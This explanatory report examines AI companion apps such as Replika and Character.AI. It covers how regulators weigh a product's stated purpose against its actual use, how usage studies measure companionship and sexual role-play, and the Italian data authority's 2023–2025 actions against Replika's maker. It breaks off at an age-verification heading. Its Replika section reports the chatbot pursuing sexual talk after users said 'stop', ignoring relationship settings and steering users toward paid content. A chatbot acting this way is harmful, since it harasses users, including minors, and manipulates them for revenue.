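# Stated and actual use of AI companion products, and how regulators deal with the difference

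## What companion products are, and why their declared purpose matters in law

An AI companion product is a chatbot designed, marketed or widely used for an ongoing personal relationship, role-play or emotional support. The user writes or speaks to a character with a name and usually a face, and the software replies as a friend, a partner, a mentor or a figure in a story. The two products that researchers have studied most are Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, and Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022. The idea is much older. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences back into questions, and people confided in it (Rijo, *Explaining companion chatbot*, 2026).

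ELIZA matched keywords to a script, whereas today's products run on large language models, which generate new text from patterns in their training text. Rijo explains that developers add three layers to the model: a description of the character's persona, a store of facts from earlier conversations, and cues that make the output seem like a person's, such as typing indicators, pauses or an "um" in a synthetic voice. Users can usually shape the character too. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps in *Playing Games with My Heart* and found settings for the character's appearance, gender, age, background story and "thoughts", along with image generation, voices and video calls.

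In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) identified 489 such apps by searching Apple's App Store and Google Play in October 2025 for "AI companion", "AI girlfriend" and "AI boyfriend". They included apps whose listings promised a lasting character, open-ended conversation and replies from a model rather than a script, and excluded those that mainly offered help with a task. They then examined 30 of the apps screen by screen. Basic chat is often free, but 19 of the 30 sold some form of enhanced chat, by subscription or for in-app currency. Character.AI's paid tier costs $9.99 a month. Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to figures from the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites.

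### One companion, a library of characters, or a general assistant

Companion products work quite differently from one another. Replika offers one character. Rauh and colleagues describe a sign-up that includes a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. The user then meets an animated figure in its own room, with a "diary" of what it supposedly did while the user was away. Brigham and colleagues place 13 of their 30 apps in the same group as Replika, in which users interact with one or a few companions and cannot publish new ones.

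Another 16 were libraries, in which users create characters and share them with other users. (The one remaining app barely worked.) Character.AI is the largest example, with more than eighteen million user-made characters by Rijo's count. Libraries often have tags such as "Adventure" or "Fantasy", leaderboards of popular characters, and "personas" that let the user play a part. Twelve of the 16 libraries used the word "characters", while seven of the eight apps that used "girlfriend", "boyfriend" or "friend" were in the single-companion group. Brigham and colleagues think libraries may lend themselves to storytelling, close to fiction or role-play. If so, a company that describes its character library as entertainment starts with a stronger case than one that describes its girlfriend app that way.

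General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built for many tasks, but some people use them for company. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, points out that these assistants converse in a humanlike tone and can recall earlier exchanges, and that many do not avoid emotional or intimate talk. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged such use but say they did not design their chatbots for emotional support.

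A single product can also be both an assistant and a companion. When Brigham and colleagues selected their apps, Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a "companions" feature on iPhones but not on Android. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) lists Grok as both a general and a companion product, with a note that the companion mode is no longer available.

### Stated, actual and foreseeable use

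Stated use is the purpose a company declares for its product. Actual use is what people do with the product, which can be measured in users, conversations, time or revenue. Foreseeable use is any use the company could reasonably expect, whether or not it declared or wanted it.

Any of the three can differ from the others. Brigham and colleagues concede that people may open a self-described companion app for reasons other than companionship. Replika's makers knew of a use that they chose not to adopt as their purpose. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, draws on a Harvard Business School case study in which the company's internal research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with physical or mental illness, or with losses such as divorce. Executives and investors considered turning Replika into a mental-health app but decided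 against it, and the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the "health and PR risks" of serving people close to a crisis. Claypool is an open critic of the industry, but the episode shows only that the use was foreseeable, and it would be just as fair to call the decision prudent as to criticize it.

A companion product rarely has a single stated use. Its maker describes it in the store listing, age rating, store privacy label, terms of service and advertisements, and again when a regulator asks questions or a user sues. These descriptions are written for different readers and may not agree. On Google Play, Replika's maker offers a "romantic partner or mentor" and better mental well-being, but a notice inside the app warns that the companion "cannot provide medical advice". Tolan's makers present its characters as "friends", but their terms forbid users to enter personal data, which people ordinarily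 share with friends.

Deepsee.io found 306 companion apps on both Google Play and the App Store, of which 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on the App Store. The stores use different rating schemes, so their ratings will not always match, but both rely on what the developer declares. Brigham and colleagues identified several apps that asked users about their sexual orientation or interests, but only one of these had declared on its App Store privacy label that it collects "sensitive info".

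### Five legal tests

Which of these statements matters, and how much, depends on the law in question.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban on deceptive business practices in US consumer law. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency judges "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so an accurate sentence in the small print may not correct a misleading headline. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For an app advertised to lonely people, that would presumably mean a reasonable lonely person. A product's purpose can be material, as can its safety and cost.

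Whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends on its intended use. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), this means the "objective intent" of those responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, such as the company knowing that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. However, merely knowing that health-care providers use an authorised device in a new way is not enough. Some wellness software is exempt. *General Wellness* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quotes the statute, under which software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing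 Is Still Key* gives the example of a smartwatch that prompts its wearer to take a walk, which is a wellness product unless its maker claims that it helps treat type 2 diabetes. Claims about relaxation or stress also count as wellness claims, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA's guidance does not make clear how these rules apply to generative AI chatbots.

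In European data-protection law, "purpose" refers to the processing of personal data rather than to the product. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to specify why it collects data and bars it from later using them in ways incompatible with that reason. A company that calls its app entertainment must still explain whether it keeps the conversations to run the chat, train a model or sell advertising. Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use data for "any purpose", which Rauh and colleagues consider a breach of the rule. Data about health or sex life need a further legal justification, however the product is labelled.

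American children's privacy law covers only children under 13, not teenagers. An operator must obtain a parent's consent before collecting a child's data if its service is "directed to children", or if it has actual knowledge that a particular user is a child. *Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists evidence of whom a service is directed to, including its subject matter, animated characters, music, where its advertisements run, reliable data on its audience, marketing plans, statements to consumers or third parties, user reviews, and the ages of users on similar services. A company whose service attracts children but does not target them as its main audience can first ask every visitor's age in a neutral way, then apply the children's rules only to those it identifies as under 13.

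Product liability law covers compensation after harm. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The European Commission's original draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, would have required courts to consider both how the company presents the product and its "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". The final law kept foreseeable use in at least one important rule, which helps injured people prove their case when a product obviously malfunctions during such use, according to the European Parliament's summary.

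### An invented app

Suppose a company sells an app called Wrenna. The company describes it as "interactive entertainment for adults" in the terms of service, as a wellness app that eases stress in the store listing, and as a girlfriend who is always available in the advertisements. The company's records show that users spend most of their time on romantic role-play, that many talk about their depression, and that a few have mentioned their sixth-grade teacher, which suggests they are children.

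The FTC would consider the three descriptions together. The romantic advertisements are the most accurate, so a user who came for a girlfriend has little reason to complain that they were misleading. The listing is more open to challenge, because someone who downloaded Wrenna to manage stress may have received a different product, and the word "entertainment" deep in the terms is unlikely to fix that.

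The claim that Wrenna "eases stress" is safe with the FDA, and Wrenna's role as a girlfriend doesn't affect that. The company's risk comes from its records, which show it knows that people talk to Wrenna about their depression. If it had also put a depression questionnaire in the sign-up, that would be further evidence that it intended Wrenna for this use. But knowing about a use is only evidence of intending it, and the outcome is hard to predict.

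A European data-protection authority would compare the purposes stated in Wrenna's privacy policy with what the company does with users' conversations. If the policy mentions only running the chat, but the company uses conversations about depression to target advertising, it has gone beyond the purpose it declared.

Even if Wrenna is described as "for adults", the FTC would examine its artwork, the placement of its advertisements and its audience to decide whether it is directed to children. If it is not, the remarks about sixth grade could still give the company actual knowledge that a user is a child, if someone there has noticed them. This creates an awkward incentive for companies not to read their users' conversations, because reading them could give the company that knowledge.

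A court hearing a liability claim under the directive would give the least weight to the terms of service. The company advertised its product as a girlfriend, so it could foresee that people would grow attached to it.

All five tests depend on more than the company's words. Deception and purpose limitation come closest to depending on words alone, because both compare the company's conduct with what it told people or failed to tell them. In medical device law, the company's words are the easiest evidence of intent, and a company that chooses its claims carefully can avoid FDA regulation unless the other evidence is strong. The rules on children and on liability depend mostly on facts, and either can apply to a company that has declared no purpose.

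### Three kinds of gap

A product's stated and actual use may differ because the statement is false, because it is true but leaves out a major use, or because something changed after launch. Each case requires different evidence.

A false statement is the simplest to prove. If Wrenna's makers told a regulator that the app has no romantic content in the same week that they advertised it as a girlfriend, the two texts would be enough to prove it, without usage data.

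An omission is harder to judge than a false statement. "Wrenna is entertainment" is true, but it leaves out what most users do there. The FTC treats an omission as misleading when the missing information was needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people. It adds that not all omissions are deceptive, even where disclosure would have helped consumers. Much therefore depends on how large the unmentioned use is and who was misled. The makers of a general assistant cannot list all of its hundreds of uses, and companionship might be a small share of them but still involve a great many people.

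With drift, the statement was true when the company made it. Wrenna might have begun as a storytelling game whose players gradually stopped telling stories and started confiding in one character. A company can also cause drift itself by adding a companion mode to an assistant. US device rules recognise in principle that a product's intended uses may change after it reaches the market. To prove drift, an investigator needs to establish when the use changed, when the company learned of the change, and how long it kept the old description afterwards.

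## What the usage data show, and why the measures disagree

Judging whether a company has left out a major use of its product, or whether that use has changed since launch, requires measuring what people do with it. The companies hold the best records of who wrote what, for how long, and who paid. Outside researchers mostly lack these records, so they study public characters, survey answers, chats that volunteers share, Reddit posts and web visits. Their figures can differ widely and all be right, because they are shares of different things. Romantic or intimate characters make up 63% of the popular characters on Character.AI, and romantic and sexual sites took 44% of British visits to companion sites, but sexual role-play was the main subject of under 8% of a set of Reddit posts.

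### Counting characters

For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected the public descriptions, such as greetings and backstories, that users had written for 5.76 million Character.AI characters from April to August 2025. They classified two English-language samples, one of the 1,468 most popular characters (by messages exchanged or users' upvotes) and one of 1,000 characters picked at random.

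The researchers called a character intimate if its text set up a physical or emotional attraction between it and the user. By that definition, 63% of the popular characters and 51% of the random ones were intimate. Only 5% and 6%, respectively, clearly ruled intimacy out, for example by making the character the user's little sister, and the rest left the possibility open. The definition is broad, since it covers a secret crush as well as a husband. But the researchers also didn't count doubtful cases as intimate, such as a set of roommates described only by their sexuality, so the percentages could be too high or too low.

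The team also read 2,078 Reddit posts and found that people mainly used the characters for intimate role-play and for making up stories or entering existing fictional worlds, and that these uses often overlapped. Many of the popular characters resembled those in romance novels. About a quarter involved a difference in power between the character and the user, such as a celebrity and his assistant, 22% involved violence or abuse, and 8% featured the mafia or another crime gang. Characters from existing games, anime and other fiction made up 39% of the popular sample and 57% of the random one. Kieserman and colleagues argue that the popular characters mostly set up a particular situation, which does not fit the common picture that all users want a lasting, partner-like relationship. In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Kieserman describes the characters as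 "more similar to fan fiction, rather than as a replacement for companionship".

This partly supports what the design of character libraries already suggested, that they can fairly be called "entertainment". A romance novel is entertainment, and acting one out seems to be too. But a character's description only reflects what its creator intended, and users may talk about something else. A user can open a conversation with a mafia boss and spend the evening talking about her exams. Some of the Reddit users in the study did use characters for support. One bonded with "parent-type" chatbots, and another rehearsed situations that had set off mental health episodes.

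A count of characters also gives each one the same weight, however many people use it. The median character in the popular sample had exchanged about 29 million messages, against 796 in the random sample. Within the popular sample, a teacher and sorcerer from a Japanese manga series, whom the team lists as non-intimate, had exchanged 842 million messages, six times as many as "Mafia Boss Fling". *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten most-used characters on the site, and the top four are anime and game characters. But a video game character can also be a love interest, so these figures don't show whether romance accounts for more or less than 63% of the messages.

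### Asking users, then reading their chats

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined conversations more directly. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month, and 237 of them also donated chats, totaling 4,664 sessions that averaged about 100 messages each. The survey and chats provided three measures of companionship for the same product.

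- Asked for their main reason for using character chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity.
- Asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".
- Of those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one session that a language model classified as companionship.

Much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. The first allowed only one answer, so a person who came mostly for fun and partly for company had to leave out the company. The second asked about a "relationship" and offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, two of which already suggest companionship. Some users may also not admit, or not realise, that they use the products for company.

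The third measure requires only one matching session per donor, and donors shared about 20 each. If each session had a one-in-eight chance of involving companionship, a donor with 20 sessions would have about a 93% chance of at least one match. The share of sessions is better evidence, and it suggests that companionship was much more common than one session in eight. Romantic role-play appeared in 68.0% of donated sessions, and emotional or social support in 80.3%.

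Those percentages describe the donated chats, not Character.AI as a whole. Donors chose which conversations to share and could redact them. They received $20 for installing a browser extension, which was required to take part. They were more often single and more willing to confide in chatbots than the people who declined. Donors might have withheld sexual chats out of embarrassment and shared romantic ones because they were fond of a character.

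The two teams disagree more deeply about what to call the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues count romantic role-play as companionship, although they accept that it may be part of a story rather than an ongoing relationship. Kieserman and colleagues would see much of it as interactive fiction. The label "emotional support" has a similar problem. The researchers' software summarised each session and then sorted the summaries, and a summary may not make clear whether the user needed comforting or was playing a character who did.

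Still, fiction doesn't explain everything in the chats. Some donors wrote about long-standing mental health problems linked to childhood trauma, and one who recalled harsh foster parents asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". Among people who gave entertainment as their main reason, 52.7% described the chatbot in relational terms such as "friend" or "emotional support". Entertainment therefore seems to be why many people come to Character.AI, but it doesn't fully describe what they do there. Under the FTC's policy on deception, the open question is whether leaving out these other uses would mislead a reasonable user.

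For some purposes, a regulator's choice of measure may not matter. By all three measures, using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, after the researchers controlled for how intensively people used them. They surveyed people only once, so the association may exist because unhappy people were more likely to seek companionship.

#### The same users a year later

The same team has since followed up with its users in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 1,182 people took a first survey and 439 took another about a year later. The researchers replaced the single "main use" question with separate ratings for each purpose, because people's uses overlapped so much, but kept the question about keywords. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number whose answers suggested companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217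 (66%).

This is the best public evidence of drift on a companion product, but the comparison excluded people who had quit, 63% of the original sample did not return, and the researchers could not see what Character.AI had changed in the meantime. The users also did not drift towards romance, as labels such as romantic or intimate partner stayed between 3% and 4%. The 2025 study had found romantic terms in 11.8% of descriptions, and the difference may come from how the team grouped the keywords. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations should consider how people use a system as well as its intended role.

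### What people post about

For *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) gathered 5,504 Reddit posts from eight companion communities and had three language models sort them, generally by majority vote. The models found that 2,500 posts were about the poster's own chatbot, and 970 of those were mainly about the relationship itself. Of those 970, 452 focused on companionship, 445 on romance and only 73 (7.5%) on sexual role-play.

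The low figure differs from the character count mostly because the two studies used different categories. Kieserman and colleagues put crushes, marriages and sexual encounters into one group, whereas Fabes separated romance from sex. Romance and sex together were the main subject of 53% of the relational posts, not far from the 63% of popular characters. The two percentages are close partly by luck, since posts and characters are such different things.

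The 7.5% measures how often people make sexual role-play the main topic of a post, which may be far less often than they engage in it. Fabes notes that users may censor themselves in public and that some communities forbid explicit material. Each post received only one main topic, so a post about companionship that mentioned sex counted as companionship. The search terms also influenced the result, because they included "soulmate", "I love" and "my Replika" but nothing sexual. The posts were hard to sort, since all three models agreed on the topic of just under half of them.

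Classifying posts by their main topic can also miss sexual use, because a complaint about platform rules may be evidence of it. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) covers 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who said they had a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. Only 6% were mainly about the relationship, while 31% dealt with technical problems and 26% with the platforms' rules. Many of the posts about rules were complaints that a filter had blocked sexual or romantic role-play. One user said he had had sex with his chatbot the previous month but now couldn't kiss her neck.

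Reddit posts help researchers learn what users value and what upsets them, especially after a company changes something. But they are a poor way to estimate how common a use is, because a contented user who writes stories every night has little reason to post about it.

### Visits, minutes and money

Qian and colleagues sorted 110 platforms by intended use and compared their web traffic from January to March 2025, using estimates from the analytics firm SimilarWeb. Romantic and sexual sites received 44% of British visits, about 5.2 million a month, and 30% of visits worldwide.

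The 44% share for romantic and sexual sites appears to be calculated without general assistants. If these sites' 5.2 million visits are 44% of the total, the total is about 12 million. But the team estimates that there are between 46 and 91 million British companion visits, including visits to general assistants for company. Romantic and sexual sites would then have a share of about 6% to 11%. The range is wide because the team had to assume that anywhere from 3.4% to 39.8% of general assistant use is companion-like.

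The 44% figure comes from sorting websites by type rather than by what people do on them. It therefore leaves out all romantic role-play on Character.AI, which Qian and colleagues treat as a mixed-use platform, but it counts a man who opens a girlfriend site to talk about his day at work. The figures also predate the launch of Grok's companion mode in July 2025.

Figures from the same study suggest that romantic and sexual sites lead by visitors, but mixed-use platforms lead by time. Worldwide, romantic and sexual sites had about 29 million different visitors a month, compared with 13 million for mixed-use platforms. But visitors to the romantic sites visited three times a month, for five minutes on average, while those on mixed-use platforms visited 16 times, for six minutes. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 435 million minutes a month for romantic sites and 1.2 billion for mixed-use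 platforms. The calculation is crude because the session lengths are averages across sites of very different sizes.

The evidence is thinnest for revenue. In one of the team's estimates, romantic and sexual companions earn 1.1% of the market's revenue. But the team found revenue data for only 4.2% of the companies in this group, which would be about two companies, and assumed $145,000 a year for the rest. The 1.1% therefore depends largely on that assumption and can't show whether sexual role-play makes a little money or a lot.

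The study also had limited coverage of mobile apps. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) estimates from app data that the leading English-language companion apps had more than 68 million monthly users in October 2025, though some people may be counted more than once. The estimate doesn't show how people used the apps.

Muldoon and Mullally also surveyed 1,160 British adults aged 18 to 24. One in ten reported intimate or sexual interactions with an AI companion, and two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. The 10% is a share of young adults, including the one in five who had never used a companion, whereas the 44% is a share of visits to companion sites by people of any age, so both figures can be correct. Some respondents may also have preferred not to report intimate or sexual interactions.

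### One thousand invented users

The measures can differ widely even when the records are perfect. Suppose a character app has 1,000 users, each of whom uses it for only one purpose. Six hundred write stories for 10 minutes a day, and 2% of them pay. Another 250 use it for friendship for 30 minutes a day, and 8% of them pay. The remaining 150 use it for sexual role-play for an hour a day, and 30% of them pay.

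| Use | Users | Minutes a day, all users | Paying users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 600 (60%) | 6,000 (27%) | 12 (16%) |
| Friendship | 250 (25%) | 7,500 (33%) | 20 (26%) |
| Sexual role-play | 150 (15%) | 9,000 (40%) | 45 (58%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 22,500 | 77 |

Most of the company's users write stories, but sexual role-play takes up more time than any other use and attracts most of the paying customers. If everyone pays the same price, it also brings in 58% of the revenue. The company can therefore emphasize user numbers to a regulator while a critic emphasizes time and payment, and both will be telling the truth. Friendship comes second on every measure, so neither side has much reason to mention it, even though a regulator worried about emotional dependence would want to know about it first.

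Counting characters would give a different figure again. If each story writer creates five characters and everyone else creates one, only 150 of the 3,400 characters (4%) are for sexual role-play.

Real people also use companion products for more than one purpose. Suppose 200 of the story writers have tried a sexual scene once. A survey that asks whether people have ever tried one would find 350 users, or 35%, while a survey about their main use would still find 15%. The 92.9% and 11.8% in the study of donated chats differ in much the same way.

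### Which measure for which question

A regulator should therefore decide what it wants to know before it asks for usage figures. To judge whether the label "entertainment" misleads customers, it could sensibly start with the share of users who have each main purpose and what users expected when they signed up. The share of time spent on each use is a useful check, because a use that takes up 40% of the time is hard to dismiss as marginal.

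Shares are much less helpful for protecting children, because the concern is how many children use the product and whether they have ever encountered sexual content on it. Character.AI has had about 20 million monthly users. If 1% of them were children who had encountered such content, that would be 200,000 children, and the company could still say that 99% of its users were unaffected. The surveys by Zhang's team and by Muldoon and Mullally covered only adults. Kieserman and colleagues found that 20% of popular characters came with a school or classroom setting, which may reflect a young audience, but adults write school stories too. Their data also predate Character.AI's October 2025 announcement that it would bar under-18s.

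The right measure of dependence is time per person, especially for the heaviest users. An average of six minutes a visit reveals little about the people in Kieserman and colleagues' sample who posted screen-time records of more than 19 hours a day. Total time wouldn't show whether many people use an app moderately or a few can hardly stop.

Revenue data help explain a company's incentives. In the invented app, a rule against sexual role-play would affect 15% of users but 58% of paying customers, so the company would have a strong reason to resist the rule or enforce it loosely. That share of paying customers does not make sexual role-play the app's main use.

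A count of characters is most useful for moderating the library. Among the popular characters whose descriptions gave an age, 21% included someone aged 13 to 17, and a moderator needs to find any of these that are sexual, however few people use them. To learn which characters shape most users' experience, the moderator would have to weight them by messages or time.

To prove drift, researchers have to ask the same question at two dates, ideally of the same people. Zhang's team improved its question about purpose between surveys, so it could no longer compare the answers directly. It could track the change only because it had kept the keywords.

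No public dataset yet shows each companion user's age, what they use the product for, how long they spend on each use and what they pay. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how Character.AI's or Replika's users divide their time between stories, friendship and sex, which of these brings in the money, or how many people do all three. The companies could work out much of this from their own records, but they would have to analyse very private conversations. Even then, they could not always tell from the text whether a user who says "I love you" to a mafia-boss chatbot is speaking for herself or for her character without asking her.

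## Replika and the Italian data protection authority

Luka launched Replika in 2017 as an AI friend. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, hoped to give lonely people a supportive companion who would always be there, according to the Time magazine article *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025). The paid tier later let users choose a romantic partner instead, and Luka's advertisements promised flirtation and intimate pictures. In 2023 Replika had about 2 million users, of whom 250,000 were paying subscribers. If only subscribers could choose a romantic partner, at most one user in eight had one.

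Luka later said that it had never intended Replika for erotic role-play, in which the user and the chatbot act out sexual scenes. That may well be true of 2017, but it is hard to believe of 2022. According to an update log kept by users and cited in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), Luka enabled Replika's avatars to send selfies in September 2022, including erotic ones from female avatars, and added erotic selfies from male avatars in December. Luka told the Italian authority in May 2023 that it had put all adult content behind a paywall, so it knew that it was selling such content. Luka had therefore caused much of the change in how people used Replika after its launch.

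### Unwanted sexual messages

Some users received sexual content they did not want. Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to keep only those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. They then used GPT-3.5, a language model, to pick out 1,040 that seemed to be complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers defined sexual harassment as unwelcome sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Human readers rejected 240 of the 1,040 reviews, and the team analysed the remaining 800.

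In 177 of these reviews, users complained that the chatbot persisted, often after they had said "no" or "stop". Another 106 described unrequested sexual pictures or requests for the user's own photos. In 85 reviews, Replika's safety features had failed. Users could vote down a reply, tell the chatbot to stop, or set the relationship to something other than romance, but none of these worked reliably. One user had chosen "brother" so that the chatbot would not flirt, but it still did. Even some people who had paid for a romantic partner found the chatbot more sexual than they wanted.

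Another 93 reviews were about sales tactics. The chatbot would start a romantic or sexual conversation, and the app would then offer a subscription to continue it. One reviewer got a prompt to view blurred lingerie pictures by the seventh message. Luka told the Italian authority that its paywall kept minors from accessing adult content, but a free user who received a blurred sexual picture had already seen some of it. Twenty-one of the reviewers said they were minors.

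The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of the reviews collected, and the monthly share never exceeded 3%. Neither figure measures how many users received unwanted sexual messages. Most people never write a review, and the team discarded the longest reviews, which may have been the most detailed, to save money. The human readers checked the reviews the model selected, but they looked for complaints it had missed only in a test sample of 500. The researchers also had no chat logs to compare with the reviews. The study is better evidence that Replika did not always follow the relationship setting, even though a user who chooses "friend" or "brother" has stated a purpose as clearly as the app allows.

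### The order of February 2023

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A chatbot has to process what people write in order to answer them, so the order amounted to a ban, and Luka blocked Replika in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cited tests by journalists, which had pointed to risks for children and emotionally vulnerable people, and app-store reviews complaining of sexual content. The authority had also examined how Replika created accounts.

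The Garante took Replika's purpose from Luka's website and its listings in the two main app stores. Luka described Replika there as a chatbot that improves users' mood and emotional well-being by helping them understand their feelings, calm anxiety, manage stress, socialise and look for love. The authority reasoned that a product meant to affect people's moods could increase the risks to vulnerable users. It did not dispute Luka's description or try to measure whether most people used the app that way. The description gave the Garante another reason to intervene, whereas under American device law a wellness description can help a company avoid regulation.

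Luka had also made several incompatible statements about who was allowed to use Replika.

| Where Luka set or stated an age limit | What it was |
|---|---|
| Privacy policy, July 2022 | Children under 13 should not submit data |
| Terms of service, September 2022 | Under-13s barred; those under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission |
| App stores, February 2023 | Rated for people aged 17 and over |
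| Account creation, February 2023 | No question about age |
| Letter to the Garante, May 2023 | Minimum age of 18 |

Luka said that Replika's privacy policy mentioned 13 because American children's privacy law required it, and that the app was rated 17+ because that was the highest rating Apple allowed. Neither reason explains why the terms of service let teenagers in with permission. Luka also said that the app already had an age gate before the order, a screen that turns away anyone whose birth date shows they are under 18. But when the Garante checked, the sign-up asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. The authority also found that users could tell the chatbot they were minors without being blocked.

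On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the ban, subject to six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy, add an age gate, stop rejected users from immediately entering another birth date, and make it easy for people to exercise their data rights. It also had to submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report inappropriate replies. None of the conditions required Luka to remove sexual content for adults.

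### Removing and restoring erotic role-play

After the February 2023 order and hostile press coverage, Luka restricted erotic role-play for users well beyond Italy, and many of them protested. By 31 March, Luka told the Garante that it allowed sexual conversations only for people who had been active users on 1 February. Existing users had therefore regained the feature within about two months. For Italy, Luka proposed a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content. It argued that asking for a payment card would serve as a further age check.

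The removal is a rough natural experiment, because Luka changed one prominent feature on a known date. Complaints about sexual harassment then fell significantly, according to Namvarpour and colleagues. Luka made other changes around the same time, including to its age checks and filters, so the removal may not explain the whole fall. Publicity is an unlikely explanation, since news stories about a chatbot harassing people are more likely to prompt complaints than discourage them. The unwanted messages seem to have depended largely on choices that Luka could reverse.

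The protests and the quick restoration also show that people actually used Replika for erotic role-play, and that this use mattered to the company. They do not show how common it was, since users who were content or relieved had little reason to post. Luka could measure this better from its records by counting how many eligible users returned to sexual conversations once it allowed them again, and how many subscribers cancelled in the meantime.

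In April 2023 the Garante sent Luka a compulsory information notice, a legally binding demand to answer questions or hand over data. It asked what data Replika collected, how Luka used them for training, how long it kept them, what the minimum age was and how Luka checked it. The authority's summary of the notice includes no question about how many users had a Replika as a romantic partner or what they talked about with it. The Garante didn't need that information to decide whether Luka had complied with data-protection law, but it would have settled much of the argument about what Replika was for.

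The evidence of harm to users is less precise. The complaints that Chang's team found on Reddit show frustration and a sense of loss at such restrictions, but not how long these feelings lasted or how many people had them. Кулецкая (2026), in *Близость по запросу* ("Closeness on Demand"), a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes research on why such changes might hurt. Psychologists analysed more than 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and surveyed 600 Americans who used it. Users who found their chatbot more caring and responsive rated their own well-being higher, but also worried more about a relationship they could not control. Кулецкая writes that when a virtual friend suddenly answers coldly after an update, some users experience something close to a breakup, although the company regards the change as a technical adjustment.

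If that is right, the people who benefited most from Replika were also the most vulnerable when Luka changed it. Many of those who lost erotic role-play were adults using a feature that Luka had sold them. The Garante was mostly concerned about children, and better age checks would have addressed that concern more directly. Luka could have closed the feature to new customers first and given existing customers notice of any further change, which would probably have spared them much of the shock.

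Luka eventually allowed erotic role-play only on accounts created before the order, and refused it to new users, who had to pass an age gate. The Garante had found no age check at sign-up before the order, so some of the older accounts could have belonged to minors, unless Luka checked them separately or the need to pay had kept children out.

### The decision of April 2025

The Garante finished its investigation two years later. It judged Replika mainly as it was on 2 February 2023 and found infringements on three grounds in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had answered the authority's questions in 2023, but it did not respond to the February 2024 formal notice of alleged infringements or ask for a hearing.

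#### Legal basis

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each way it uses personal data. Luka used people's messages mainly to generate the chatbot's replies and to improve the underlying language model. It told the Garante that it relied on its contract with users for the replies and on its "legitimate interest" for improving the model. Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without consent unless people's rights outweigh its interest.

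Luka had not told users which legal basis it relied on for each use of their data. The privacy policy in force in February 2023 mentioned necessity for the service, user consent and legal authorisation, but did not link any of these to a particular use. It gave no basis for developing the model. Luka later produced an internal assessment that separated running the service from developing the model, but the document was undated, so Luka could not use it to prove that it had done this work before the order. The Garante therefore found that Luka had failed to identify its legal bases in time. It left the question of whether those bases would have been valid to a separate investigation.

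This finding would have been the same even if every user had wanted only a friend. Luka said it removed names and other identifiers from fragments of conversations, shuffled the fragments, and used them to improve the model. The Garante accepted that a later policy, from February 2024, had corrected the failure to state the legal bases.

#### Transparency

Luka offered Replika in Italy but provided its privacy policy only in English. The policy did not distinguish between chatting and model development, specify how long Luka kept the data, or make clear that the service was only for adults. Luka also used the policy to ask users to consent to the transfer of their data to the United States, but told the Garante that no such transfer took place. Luka stored data on American servers but said it collected them directly from users, which it evidently did not regard as a transfer in the legal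 sense. An ordinary reader would have struggled to work this out from the policy.

By 2025 Luka had added a clear statement that Replika was for adults. But its privacy policy still appeared only in English, gave no storage periods and could mislead people about data transfers.

#### Age verification

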